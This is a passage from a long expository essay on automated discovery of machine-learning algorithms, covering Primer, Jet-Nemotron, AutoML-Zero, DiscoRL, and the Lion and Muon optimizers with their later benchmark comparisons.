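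In a larger test with 1.9 billion weights, Primer needed a third of the compute to match a standard Transformer. On 27 language tasks, it did better on five, worse on one and about the same on the rest. Primer also beat the standard Transformer in three codebases with no extra tuning, whereas most of the human proposals that Narang, Fedus and colleagues rebuilt in a single codebase had made no meaningful difference.

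These results warrant caution, partly because So and colleagues ran all the tests themselves, on models far smaller than the largest of the time. In a second type of Transformer, which reads a complete input before it writes, Primer did no better than the strengthened baseline. The search also picked up one change that multiplied certain values by −1.12 to no effect, and another that generally reduced quality. A wider internal layer helped a great deal at 35 million weights but less in larger models, which is the usual risk of searching on a small proxy task.

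Even a twofold saving is hard to explain if researchers had already found all the useful improvements. By 2021 people had been improving the Transformer for four years, yet a blind search found an improvement as simple as squaring one function. Mathematically similar functions had appeared in earlier neural network research, but So and colleagues knew of no one who had shown that they help in Transformers. Both main changes are small additions to a working design, the kind of change that evolutionary search finds most easily. The result is therefore good evidence that people had missed improvements close to the existing design, but very little evidence about ideas that would require rebuilding the whole network.

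### Architecture search for language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent searches on language models often try to make them more efficient using components people have already invented. *Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu et al., 2025), from the chip company Nvidia, is a prominent example. In ordinary "full" attention, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. With linear attention, the work grows only in proportion to the length, but models that use it tend to be less accurate on difficult tasks. The team wanted to mix the two kinds to get the speed of linear attention and the accuracy of full attention.

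Gu and colleagues started with a language model that was already trained and kept a large part of its weights fixed. This made trials cheap enough to run on a model of useful size, so the team didn't have to rely on tiny proxy models. The work had four stages:

1. An automated search worked out which layers most needed full attention. The smaller of the two final models kept it in only two layers.
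2. The researchers compared existing types of linear attention, all designed by people, and chose the most accurate.
3. They designed an improved version themselves.
4. A small automated search tried different sizes for its internal parts.

The last stage raised the average score on mathematics from 32.8% to 34.9%, whereas the new human design had raised it only from 32.3% to 32.8%. The comparison slightly favours the search, because it could use more weights as long as the model stayed about as fast.

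On very long texts, the finished model generates output up to 53.6 times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B, an open model of similar size, and is at least as accurate on the team's benchmarks. It is about 12 times as fast as the older Qwen model that Gu and colleagues started from, measured at a somewhat shorter length. Much of the speed comes from linear attention itself, since RWKV7, a purely linear model, runs slightly faster still. Their achievement was to get that speed without losing accuracy. The new model scores 60.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 59.5% for the starting model and 41.0% for RWKV7.

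These gains make a model more efficient to run, so they don't count as a speedup in training compute. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their designs may not be the best for a model trained from scratch. Jet-Nemotron shows that the stock of undiscovered algorithms included large gains in running efficiency, and that a mix of human design and modest search was enough to find them.

*Nemotron-Flash* (2025) reports that a hybrid model found by architecture search beat every comparison model of about 500 million weights by at least 1.2 percentage points on commonsense reasoning. *LLMForge* (2026) applies architecture search to language models for small devices, taking the hardware into account.

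Opinions of neural architecture search still differ. In *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026) credit it with "remarkable success" and with greatly reducing the need for human intervention. Woehrle and colleagues point out that searches for sequence models, including recent hybrids, have usually rearranged high-level components that people had already defined. Both descriptions fit Jet-Nemotron, where automated search decided where to place the attention layers and how large their parts should be, while people supplied every type of attention available to it.

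## AutoML-Zero and DiscoRL: searching for whole learning rules

Architecture searches don't change how a network is trained. AutoML-Zero searched for the training method too, and started without attention layers, convolutions or an existing network. Good programs are extremely rare in this space, as Real and colleagues note, whereas designers had filled the popular architecture spaces with good networks. AutoML-Zero is therefore a much better test of how much the results depend on the search method.

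### Programs built from school mathematics

Each candidate is a program with three functions, Setup, Predict and Learn. Its memory holds single numbers, vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (grids of numbers). The full list has 65 operations, such as adding, multiplying and taking a sine. Real and colleagues chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, and excluded derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

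The main experiments started with empty programs and used regularized evolution. A mutation could insert or remove one instruction, replace all the instructions in one function with random ones, or change one part of an instruction, such as where it stores its result.

Almost all the candidate programs are useless, so the team made each test use very little compute. They shrank each picture from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. They also ran every program on a few fixed examples and compared its predictions with those of earlier programs to find duplicates, which made the search four times as fast. The largest experiments used 10,000 processes, each on its own processor core, for five days. At the speeds the team reports, one such experiment could test about 10 trillion programs, hundreds of millions of times as many as the evolutionary search for image classifiers tested.

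### How rare the good programs are

Before searching for new algorithms, Real and colleagues measured the density of acceptable algorithms, meaning the share of programs with a lower error than a hand-designed method. The simplest case was linear regression, where the right answer is a weighted sum of eight input numbers. A long random search found one acceptable program in 10 million. On other simple tasks, the density fell as low as one in a trillion.

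The problem is even harder than these figures suggest, because random search would have found nothing without help. The team allowed only operations that a known solution needs, and fixed the length of each function to match that solution. For linear regression, for example, Learn had exactly four instructions because the standard method needs four.

AutoML-Zero then gave evolution the same total number of trials as random search, divided into runs of 10,000 programs. One successful program can fill a population with copies of itself, so the paper counted at most one success per run. On linear regression, evolution still found acceptable programs five times as often as random search, succeeding in roughly one run out of 200. Its lead grew on harder tasks.

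Random search and evolution explored the same programs and were given the same test, so the same number of good algorithms was available to both. The difference in how many they found therefore came from the search method. For the next task, the team labelled the data with a small neural network, so they knew that a solution existed. Evolution found one, but random search could not.

Evolution outperforms random search because it can keep a half-finished program that scores slightly better than the others. In a made-up example, a working algorithm needs five particular instructions, and a random draw gets each one right once in 25 tries. Random search would get all five right in about one program in 10 million. If each correct instruction improved the score by itself, a search that kept every improvement would need only about 125 tries. Evolution's actual lead on linear regression was far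 smaller, which suggests that most half-finished programs scored no better than useless ones. But even a few helpful intermediate steps save more tries as programs get longer.

### Backpropagation, found again

The network that labelled the data had two layers of weights. When Real and colleagues scored candidate programs on only one task, evolution copied the network's structure and wrote its exact weights into the program. Fixed weights fail when a program has to handle many tasks with different weights. With 100 tasks, evolution produced a Learn function that works out the weights from examples using backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks.

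The evolved function calculates the error and multiplies it by a learning rate, which sets the size of each change. It calculates a change to the second layer, uses that layer's existing weights to calculate how much each part of the first layer contributed to the error, and then adjusts the first layer, followed by the second. Calculating these changes normally requires derivatives, and the evolved function uses a step function that equals the derivative of the network's ReLU function. The second layer's update is approximate because it reflects whether each unit was active but not how strongly.

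The result is less surprising than it sounds, since the team had again limited the operations to those a two-layer network uses. They dropped this restriction in the main experiments, which allowed 58 operations in Predict and in Learn. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of picture from CIFAR-10 or two handwritten digits. In 13 of 20 experiments, the best program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs it had not seen during the search.

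The team then tuned the constants of the best program and tested it on full-sized CIFAR-10 pictures. It classified 84.06% correctly, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for a simpler linear method. The comparison was generous to the hand-designed methods, because the team tuned them with as much computation as it had used to both discover and tune the evolved program. The program also beat the two-layer network on three other sets of pictures, by 0.4 to 3 percentage points.

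Unlike the two-layer network, the evolved algorithm adds random noise to its inputs, multiplies input values by one another, and rescales each update to a standard length. It also predicts, in a roundabout way, with the sum of all the weights it has held during training. Predict ends by replacing the current weights with this sum, and Learn begins by restoring them. The swap has no effect while the two functions alternate, but in the final test only Predict runs, so the sum stays in place. People had long averaged weights for the same purpose, and on these tasks a sum gives the same answers as an average.

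### What rediscovery is evidence of

In other experiments, Real and colleagues started from the rediscovered neural network and changed the task to see how evolution would adapt. They ran each version 30 times, along with 30 control runs without the change.

| Change to the task | What evolution added | Runs | Control runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples instead of 800 | Random noise inside the network ("noisy ReLU") | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
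| 10 passes over the data instead of 100 | A learning rate that shrinks during training | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Ten categories of picture instead of two | A learning rate calculated from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The first two additions are familiar techniques for these problems. The third may be new. The team cite no earlier version of it and don't know why it helps.

Rediscovering backpropagation and learning-rate decay without a description of either is good evidence that the search could reach useful ideas and select them. It is less clear what this implies about undiscovered ideas. Suppose the search was equally likely to find any good idea within easy reach. If half of those ideas had been unknown in 2020, the chance that six finds would all be familiar would be 1 in 64. Under the equal-likelihood assumption, the long list of familiar techniques therefore suggests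 that people had already found most of the good ideas within easy reach.

But the search wasn't equally likely to find every idea. Small changes that help immediately are easy for evolution to find, and many of them are easy for people to find too. A search that starts from an empty program has to rediscover decades of human work before it can find anything new. AutoML-Zero's baseline was also a two-layer network, far behind the best image classifiers of 2020, so the search could succeed without coming close to the best human methods. Primer started from a Transformer that people had been improving for years, and the same kind of evolution found changes that nobody had shown to help.

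The way people interpreted the results could also have hidden new ideas. Raw evolved code is hard to understand, so in the adaptation experiments the team looked for patterns that appeared in several independent runs. This sensibly excludes accidents, but it favours ideas that are easy to find. How often an idea recurs can also help estimate how many others a search has missed, although a pattern that appears in all 30 runs gives little information about ideas that would appear in one run in a thousand.

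The known ideas that the search missed are more informative. Programs handled one example at a time, so they could not express batch normalization, which uses statistics from many examples. They could not express convolution either. The language had no loops or function calls, so evolution would have had to discover each layer of a many-layered network separately. These omissions include some of the most valuable ideas in image recognition, and a search that could not find them gives little evidence that no others of similar value remain.

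Evolved programs were also hard to test on new tasks, because a program might set its learning rate with a formula that happened to give a good value on the search tasks and a bad one elsewhere. Real and colleagues had to find such formulas by hand and replace them with constants they could tune. Without that work, a good algorithm could have looked bad on any new task.

### DiscoRL: a learning rule that is itself a network

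Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, receives rewards, and adjusts its network to earn more. People normally write the rule for these adjustments as equations. In DQN, a well-known rule from 2015, the network learns to estimate future reward. The target for each estimate is the reward the agent just received plus its estimate for the next situation.

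Searching for such rules in the AutoML-Zero way takes a lot of compute, because every candidate has to train agents in a simulated environment. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) left direct evolution of programs out of its experiments for this reason. (Lion, an optimizer that grew out of AutoML-Zero, came from such a search, but for ordinary training, where testing a candidate takes less compute.) The alternative is meta-learning, which represents the rule as a neural network and trains that network.

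Early results were modest. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, 2020) trained a rule only on toy environments. Training produced a substitute for estimates of future reward, and the rule achieved "non-trivial performance" on Atari games. Two years later, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* reported that attempts to discover rules with minimal built-in structure had so far been unsuccessful.

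DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, applied meta-learning on a much larger scale. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, explain that the rule is a "meta-network" that starts with random values. The discovery process works like this:

1. Many agents play at the same time, each in its own environment. Each agent's network produces probabilities for its possible actions, an estimate of future reward, and a set of extra predictions with no assigned meaning.
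2. The meta-network reads the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets for both the probabilities and the extra predictions.
3. The agent adjusts its weights so that its outputs move towards these targets.
4. The system estimates how well the updated agents perform, then works backwards through their updates to calculate how each value in the meta-network should change to make them perform better. This calculation gives the meta-gradient.

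At first the targets are meaningless and the agents learn nothing useful. As the cycle repeats, the meta-network produces targets that help agents learn better. The researchers then freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games, so its results on other games are better evidence of a general rule than its Atari score. Oh and colleagues tested it unchanged on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30, then added both to the training set to produce Disco103. They also tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither had used in training. They report that DiscoRL beat the best existing methods on some benchmarks and was competitive on others.

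Results improved with the number, variety and difficulty of the training environments, and with the total amount of experience. Comparing Disco57 with Disco103 can't separate these causes, because Disco103 was trained on more environments and the added ones were harder.

Some of what DiscoRL learned had no obvious human precedent, unlike most of what AutoML-Zero produced. Oh and colleagues found that DiscoRL's extra predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards and about how uncertain the agent would soon be about which action to take. But the rule can't be understood just by reading it. According to Asystemoffields, in *disco-103*, Disco103 contains 754,778 adjustable values, whereas the backpropagation program that AutoML-Zero rediscovered fits in about 15 lines of code.

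### Tests by other researchers

DeepMind released Disco103, and others have since compared it with hand-designed rules. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) found that the ranking depends on the task. In an endless ball-catching game, Disco103 scored 0.94 and DQN 0.77, where 1 is ideal play. In a tracking task, DQN scored 0.96 and Disco103 0.73. On increasingly hard exploration puzzles, Disco103 got no further than DQN or an older rule called A2C.

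Disco103's apparent advantage over DQN in adapting to change disappeared when both methods could store the same amount of past experience to learn from again. Luo reversed the controls partway through training and measured performance after the change. Disco103 scored 0.52 higher than DQN when their stores differed in size, but DQN scored slightly higher, by 0.09, when the stores were equal.

In the same tests, Disco103's memory, which builds up as an agent trains, helped agents learn from rewards of very different sizes. With the memory working, agents learned the ball-catching game when Luo multiplied every reward by factors from a thousandth to a thousand. When Luo kept resetting the memory, agents failed once rewards were smaller than normal. People have designed methods that adjust to the size of rewards, and the discovery process produced a mechanism that helps with the same problem.

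*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested Disco103 on tasks where several agents learn together, which were not among the tasks used to discover it. In a navigation task, a hand-designed rule called MAPPO did better after about 131,000 steps, but Disco103 overtook it when training lasted eight times as long. A search that relied on the shorter test would have rejected the rule that did better with longer training.

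*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, November 2026) is the closest thing to a small replication of DiscoRL's discovery process. It used the same procedure with smaller agents and replaced the human-designed games with 16 artificial ones, whose behaviour and rewards came from random neural networks. Its rule was trained on about 225 million steps of experience, whereas Disco57 needed about 34 billion, roughly 150 times as many, to reach its best version.

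Gaspard's rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 games tested, including four artificial and six human-designed games that it had not trained on. DQN still beat it on 25 of the 26. The table gives average scores (higher is better) on the human-designed games.

| Game | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
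| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 also lost to DQN on four of these six games, but the conditions differed from those in DeepMind's tests. Agents used small networks, read the Atari console's memory instead of the screen, and trained for 4 million steps, whereas DeepMind's Atari agents trained for 200 million. Results also varied widely between agents. On Space Invaders, three agents trained by Gaspard's rule scored about 280 and the other two scored below 35.

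### How far scale replaced insight

DiscoRL is better evidence than AutoML-Zero that scale can replace insight, because the rule it found competed with rules that experts had spent years refining. Nobody specified what the agents' extra predictions should mean. The earlier rule from toy environments, Gaspard's small run and DiscoRL all used broadly the same idea, but only DiscoRL, the largest effort, produced a rule that could compete with the best. The games and agents also differed, so scale may not explain the whole difference. Still, anyone judging meta-learning by its 2022 results would have underestimated it.

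Scale wasn't the only reason DiscoRL succeeded, though. Its meta-gradient shows how to change each of the rule's hundreds of thousands of values, while a random mutation has to be tried before anyone knows whether it helps. DiscoRL therefore isn't a weak searcher in the sense that AutoML-Zero is, even though it has no understanding of why a change works. Its success gives little reason to think that blind mutation would have found the same rule with the same computation. Even with the meta-gradient, Gaspard reports, discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores.

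People also limited what the rule could be. They chose what the meta-network reads, required it to teach by setting targets, and built in the estimate of future reward. The rule can give an extra prediction a new meaning, but however much experience it gets, it can't redesign the agent's network or replace the optimizer that updates the weights.

DiscoRL shows that, within that frame, there was at least one undiscovered rule better than many that people had designed. It doesn't show how many others there are, or how well one would do on kinds of task researchers haven't tried. The mixed results against DQN suggest that a rule can be excellent on standard benchmarks without being better everywhere.

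Better-informed searches can need far fewer trials. Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of finding reinforcement learning rules, including one in which a language model was given the scores of earlier candidates and proposed the next. Searches that use a language model this way typically test tens of candidates instead of thousands. Google DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve, which combines a language model with evolutionary search, to look for learning rules for games with hidden information. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes one result, VAD-CFR, as an unintuitive new variant of an established method that beat the best existing methods. But Goldie and colleagues found that the language model worked well only when it had a good algorithm to start from, whereas AutoML-Zero started from empty programs and DiscoRL from random values.

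## Lion and Muon: what a program search found and what it could not express

Google's search for a better optimizer also started from a good algorithm. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) filled a population with copies of AdamW, the standard optimizer, and evolved them to produce Lion. The following year, Keller Jordan and six others designed Muon, which developers have since used to train large language models such as Kimi K2. The two are useful to compare because Chen and colleagues published every operation their programs could use, so anyone can check whether their search could have found Muon.

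### What an optimizer does

At each training step, the computer uses a batch of examples to calculate a gradient for every weight, which measures how steeply the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. The optimizer turns these gradients into changes to the weights. The simplest rule moves each weight against its gradient, by a distance proportional to the gradient's size. But gradients vary from batch to batch and are much larger in some parts of a network than in others.

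AdamW deals with both problems by keeping two running averages for each weight. One, m, averages the gradient g, and the other, v, averages its square. A typical version is:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

w ← w − η(m/√v + λw)

Here w is the weight, η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and λ is the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. If a weight's gradient stays at 5 for a long time, m and √v both settle at 5 and their ratio is 1. If the gradient stays at 0.05, the ratio is also 1, so the weight moves equally fast in both cases. If the gradient keeps switching between 5 and −5, m stays close to zero while √v stays at 5, so the weight hardly moves.

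AdamW does this calculation separately for every weight. Researchers call such a rule elementwise.

### A search that started from AdamW

Each candidate in Chen and colleagues' search was a short program that took the weights, their gradients, the learning rate and two stored values per weight, and returned the change to make to the weights. Programs could be any length and could use about 45 mathematical functions. A mutation inserted a statement, deleted one or changed one of a statement's inputs.

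Good programs are rare in this space too. The team first tested over 2 million random programs on a task that needed little compute, and the best was significantly worse than AdamW. It therefore used regularized evolution with tournaments of two, starting from a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW.

Each run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but software recognised most of them as duplicates, so only 20,000 to 30,000 needed testing. Each test trained a tiny network, such as a two-layer Transformer, for up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips. A run used 100 chips for about three days. Five runs and a further round that started from the best program so far took about 3,000 chip-days in total.

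Chen and colleagues also tested two simpler methods, random search and a search that could change only AdamW's constants, giving each four times as much compute as a run of evolution. Evolution clearly beat both, so, at least on the proxy tasks, it had found more than better settings for AdamW.

### Meta-overfitting

Scores on the proxy tasks were a poor guide to performance on larger tasks. The networks that the team wanted to improve took over 10,000 times as much computation to train as the proxies did. When the team checked programs on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy, programs found later in the search often did worse than earlier ones, even though their proxy scores were still rising. Chen and colleagues call this meta-overfitting. The search was favoring programs that suited quirks of the proxy tasks, much as an overfitted network learns quirks of its training examples.

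The decline began about 15% of the way through one run and about 90% of the way through another. Across 50 runs, about half started to decline early, while a few did so much later. The runs that declined later tended to produce optimizers that worked better on large tasks.

The team chose among the candidates by testing them on progressively larger tasks. A program that beat AdamW on a task ten times the size of the proxy was then tested on one a hundred times the size of the proxy. This removes programs that work only on tiny networks, but it can't recover an optimizer that does badly on tiny networks and well on large ones, because the search has already discarded it.

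### How people turned the evolved program into Lion

The winning program was a working optimizer with 21 statements, but several steps had no obvious purpose. Chen and colleagues simplified it, partly with software and partly by hand.

| What the evolved program contained | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Eight statements with no effect on the result, such as the tangent of a constant | Software removed them |
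| A limit on the gradient's size, then its arcsine | The researchers removed both after seeing no loss of quality |
| A hyperbolic cosine applied to one stored value | They removed it, because the next step overwrites that value |
| m divided by the square root of m² | They replaced it with sign(m), which is equivalent |
| Two averaging steps, with constants of about 0.9 and 1.1 | They merged the effect of both into one running average with a constant of 0.99 |

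What remained is Lion:

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

The sign function returns 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, so, apart from weight decay, every weight moves the same distance at each step. Lion stores one running average per weight instead of AdamW's two, which saves memory.

The evolved program still resembles AdamW. AdamW divides m by the square root of an average of g², and the evolved program divides m by the square root of m², which gives the sign of m. The list of functions included sign, but evolution reached the same result by altering a division that was already there.

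Besides tidying the evolved program, people decided which steps were accidents and rounded the constants. The exact constants multiply to 0.998, while the rounded values, 0.9 and 1.1, multiply to 0.99, which Lion uses by default. An average with a constant of 0.998 reaches about five times further back than one with 0.99.

Using only the sign was not new either, since signSGD, proposed in 2018, already did so. But Lion's second constant, which lets the stored average change more slowly than the blend that sets the direction, improved results in Chen and colleagues' tests. On ImageNet, a small vision Transformer reached 79.5% accuracy with Lion and 78.9% with AdamW. With the sign rule and a single constant, it reached only 78.2%.

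### What Chen and colleagues claimed for Lion

Lion's largest reported gains were on images. In one comparison, a vision Transformer trained with Lion matched a larger one trained with AdamW while using a third of the compute, or a fifth on a version of the test with corrected labels. For a model that generates images, Lion reduced the number of training steps by a factor of 2.3. On two small text collections, it trained language models 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Google also used Lion in the system that predicts clicks on its search ads.

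In other tests Lion had little or no advantage. Chen and colleagues trained language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights on a large, high-quality text collection, and the models trained with Lion predicted text as well as those trained with Adafactor, a relative of AdamW. Lion's models scored slightly higher on benchmarks, but the researchers consider text prediction arguably the more reliable measure. Lion also brought little or no gain on one text-to-image model, on a language model that fills in missing words, and on ResNets, the older convolutional image networks. The researchers suggest that the optimizer matters less when good data is plentiful, and companies train their largest language models on such data.

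### Muon's update, worked for one matrix

Most of a network's weights belong to matrices, grids of numbers that turn a layer's inputs into its outputs. An elementwise optimizer ignores this arrangement and would make the same changes if someone shuffled the grid. Muon uses it. For each matrix W with gradient matrix G, it keeps a running total M and then applies a step called orthogonalization:

M ← 0.95M + G

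W ← W − η × orthogonalize(M)

To see what orthogonalization does, suppose M has the rows (3.1, 1.7) and (1.7, 3.1). Multiplying it by the input (1, 1) gives (4.8, 4.8), which is 4.8 times the input. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1.4, −1.4), which is 1.4 times the input. If the optimizer used M directly, it would change the layer's response to the first pattern more than three times as much as its response to the second. Orthogonalization keeps the two directions but sets both multipliers, called singular values, to 1.

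Calculating singular values exactly is slow, so Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only multiplication and addition. First it divides M by its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which is 5 here. It then repeats a step such as:

X ← 2X − 1.5(XXᵀ)X + 0.5(XXᵀ)²X

Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. The formula leaves the directions unchanged and turns each strength s into 2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵, which moves any value between 0 and 1 towards 1.

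| | Diagonal entries | Other entries | Strength along (1, 1) | Strength along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 3.1 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| M divided by its norm | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| After one step | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| After two steps | 0.93 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| After three steps | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Muon replaces the numbers 2, −1.5 and 0.5 with 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315 and takes five steps. These values raise weak directions faster but leave the strengths between about 0.7 and 1.3, which does little harm in practice.

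Lion would instead replace each entry of the same matrix with its sign. All four entries are positive, so the result would be a matrix of four 1s, which has strengths of 2 and 0. This update would change the layer's response to (1, 1) but not to (1, −1). AdamW would do the same if the gradients stayed constant.

In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) recommend using Muon only for the matrices inside a network and AdamW for everything else, including the first and last layers. They claim that using Muon makes a network learn over 30% more from the same data and adds less than 3% to training time.

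Why orthogonalization helps is only partly clear. A common explanation is that a few strong directions otherwise dominate each update, while weaker directions are also useful for learning. This seems incomplete, because it implies that the most accurate orthogonalization should work best. But *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?*, which carefully tuned several such methods, found that SOAP gained more per step than Muon, although Muon evens out the directions' strengths more accurately.

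### Why Lion's search could not have found Muon

Most of the functions available to Chen and colleagues' programs are elementwise, such as addition, square roots, logarithms and sines. A few work on a whole array and return a single number, such as its norm or the dot product of two arrays. Others blend two arrays, limit an array's size or supply a constant such as π. The programs had no function for multiplying matrices or swapping rows and columns. The dot product couldn't replace matrix multiplication, because it treats each array as one long list and the programs couldn't pick out a single row.

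Chen and colleagues published before Muon existed, but it follows from their list of functions that no program in their search space could compute Muon's update. Suppose that at the first step of training, when the stored values are all zero, all the weights in a matrix are equal and its gradient has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The two entries in the top row have the same weight, gradient and stored values. Every function on the list would treat them identically, so any program in the space would change both weights by the same amount, but orthogonalization gives 0.89 for one and 0.45 for the other.

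Muon therefore lay outside the search's reach. It needed nothing exotic, though, since it stores one value per weight, fewer than AdamW.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space was biased towards optimizers like the popular ones and lacked the functions needed for "advanced second-order algorithms", which use information about how the gradients of different weights vary together. One of their examples is Shampoo, a 2018 optimizer closely related to Muon.

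It is unclear whether adding matrix multiplication would have let the search find Muon. Evolution would still have had to assemble several statements, but the table shows that a single Newton–Schulz step partly evens out the strengths, so a half-finished version might have scored well enough to survive. AutoML-Zero had matrix operations and ran far more trials, yet the most advanced optimizer-like idea it reported was rescaling each update to a standard length. Its tasks were tiny, though, so this is weak evidence about what a search starting from AdamW would have done.

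A smaller search had the same limitation. In *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, Marfinetz (2025) combined seven ready-made terms, all elementwise, in a 13-hour run on one graphics processor. The best result added a sign term to AdamW's usual ratio and beat Adam on three small image tasks. Marfinetz takes the reappearance of the sign as independent support for it. But the sign of the gradient was one of the seven terms, so the search was always likely to try it, and the search included no matrix methods to compare it with.

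### Lion, Muon and SOAP under equal tuning

By 2025 researchers had claimed that about ten new optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW, but few companies had adopted any of them. Two groups posted large comparisons in September 2025 to find out why.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) compared AdamW with ten alternatives. For smaller models, the researchers tuned every setting of every optimizer, one at a time, until further changes stopped helping. They used the pattern in those results to predict good settings for larger models. They measured speedup as the amount of text AdamW would need to reach the same error as the other optimizer, divided by the amount the other optimizer used.

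No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the gains shrank as models grew. Muon and SOAP reached 1.3 to 1.4 times AdamW's speed with 0.1 billion weights, about 1.3 with 0.3 to 0.5 billion, and only 1.1 with 1.2 billion. At the largest size, Muon had lower error than AdamW but did no better on downstream benchmarks, averaging 67.0% to AdamW's 67.2%. Lion was sometimes slightly faster than AdamW and never more than 5% slower, but it fell further behind as models grew.

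Wen, Hall and colleagues trace most of the earlier claims to weak baselines. Many papers had copied AdamW's learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. On a model with 0.1 billion weights, changing only that number made AdamW twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of the claimed gains. Other papers gave both optimizers the same settings, which is unfair because Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. Some stopped the comparison partway through training, although the optimizers' ranking can reverse when the learning rate falls near the end.

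Every optimizer that beat AdamW by a wide margin in these tests used matrix multiplication. The elementwise optimizers, whether designed by people or found by evolution, all averaged less than 1.2 times AdamW's speed. Lion's small gain therefore looks typical of elementwise rules for this kind of training.

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025), the other benchmark, reported partly different results. It covered 2,900 trained models, the largest with 0.72 billion weights. At that size the two best optimizers were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average to AdamW, and MARS, which reduces the noise in gradients. Both are elementwise. Muon did much better in a version that applies weight decay to all the weights, and SOAP did well under most conditions. Lion did poorly with small batches, where noise can easily flip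 a gradient's sign, and improved greatly with larger ones.

Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size. Semenov's team did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while the Stanford team used at least 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, which favours methods that average gradients more. The Stanford team also tuned Muon's learning rate separately for different parts of the network.

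If Semenov and colleagues are right about AdEMAMix, elementwise rules can perform better than Lion suggests. But Lion's search couldn't have found AdEMAMix either, because that optimizer needs three stored values per weight and Chen and colleagues allowed only two. The limit was sensible, since it ensured that new optimizers would never need more memory than AdamW, but it excluded one of the two best optimizers in the later benchmark.

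### Larger models in 2026

The Stanford researchers extrapolated the trend in their benchmark to a model with 7 billion weights and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW.

Later work on bigger models doesn't support this, though the conditions differed. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) trained models with up to 72 billion weights, 8 billion of them active at a time, on a trillion tokens or more. Muon and SOAP consistently reached a lower error than AdamW, and the difference grew with the batch size. AdamW deteriorated with very large batches, while the other two stayed stable with as many as 100 million tokens per batch. Larger batches matter commercially because they let more chips work at once.

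Benchmark scores for the 72-billion-weight model were less one-sided. Trained with Muon and a batch twice the size, it averaged 63.5% on coding and 80.8% on mathematics, compared with 59.0% and 84.0% with AdamW. Khona and colleagues also set learning rates with a rule that equalises the size of the updates, rather than tuning each optimizer from scratch. SOAP needed fixing first, because its original form used outdated gradient statistics and so trained an 8-billion-weight model badly.

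The Stanford group found one reason why Muon's lead had been shrinking. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), they replaced weight decay with a rule called Hyperball, which rescales each matrix after every step to keep its norm constant and fixes the size of each update relative to the matrix. At 1.2 billion weights, plain Muon again saved about 10%, while Muon with Hyperball trained 20–30% faster than AdamW, and the advantage grew with longer training. A run with 8 billion weights also ended with a lower error than AdamW's, but the researchers had chosen the settings by hand at that size.

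Another 2026 paper, *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors*, measured a larger gain for plain Muon. AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as plain Muon to reach the same error, and 2.01 times as much as the paper's modified version of Muon. These figures exclude the optimizers' own computation.

Muon's extra computation can cancel its benefit. *When Does Muon Actually Win* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on small models with one chip. Muon won every comparison that gave both the same data. With equal training time, Muon won on images but AdamW won on language, because the standard Muon code spent over half the training time on the optimizer. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for image generators with 1.3 to 15 billion weights. Muon's advantage per step held at every size, but its extra computation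 and communication between chips offset some or all of it. Better code reduces this overhead, and Wen, Hall and colleagues cite work that brought it below 10% of each step.

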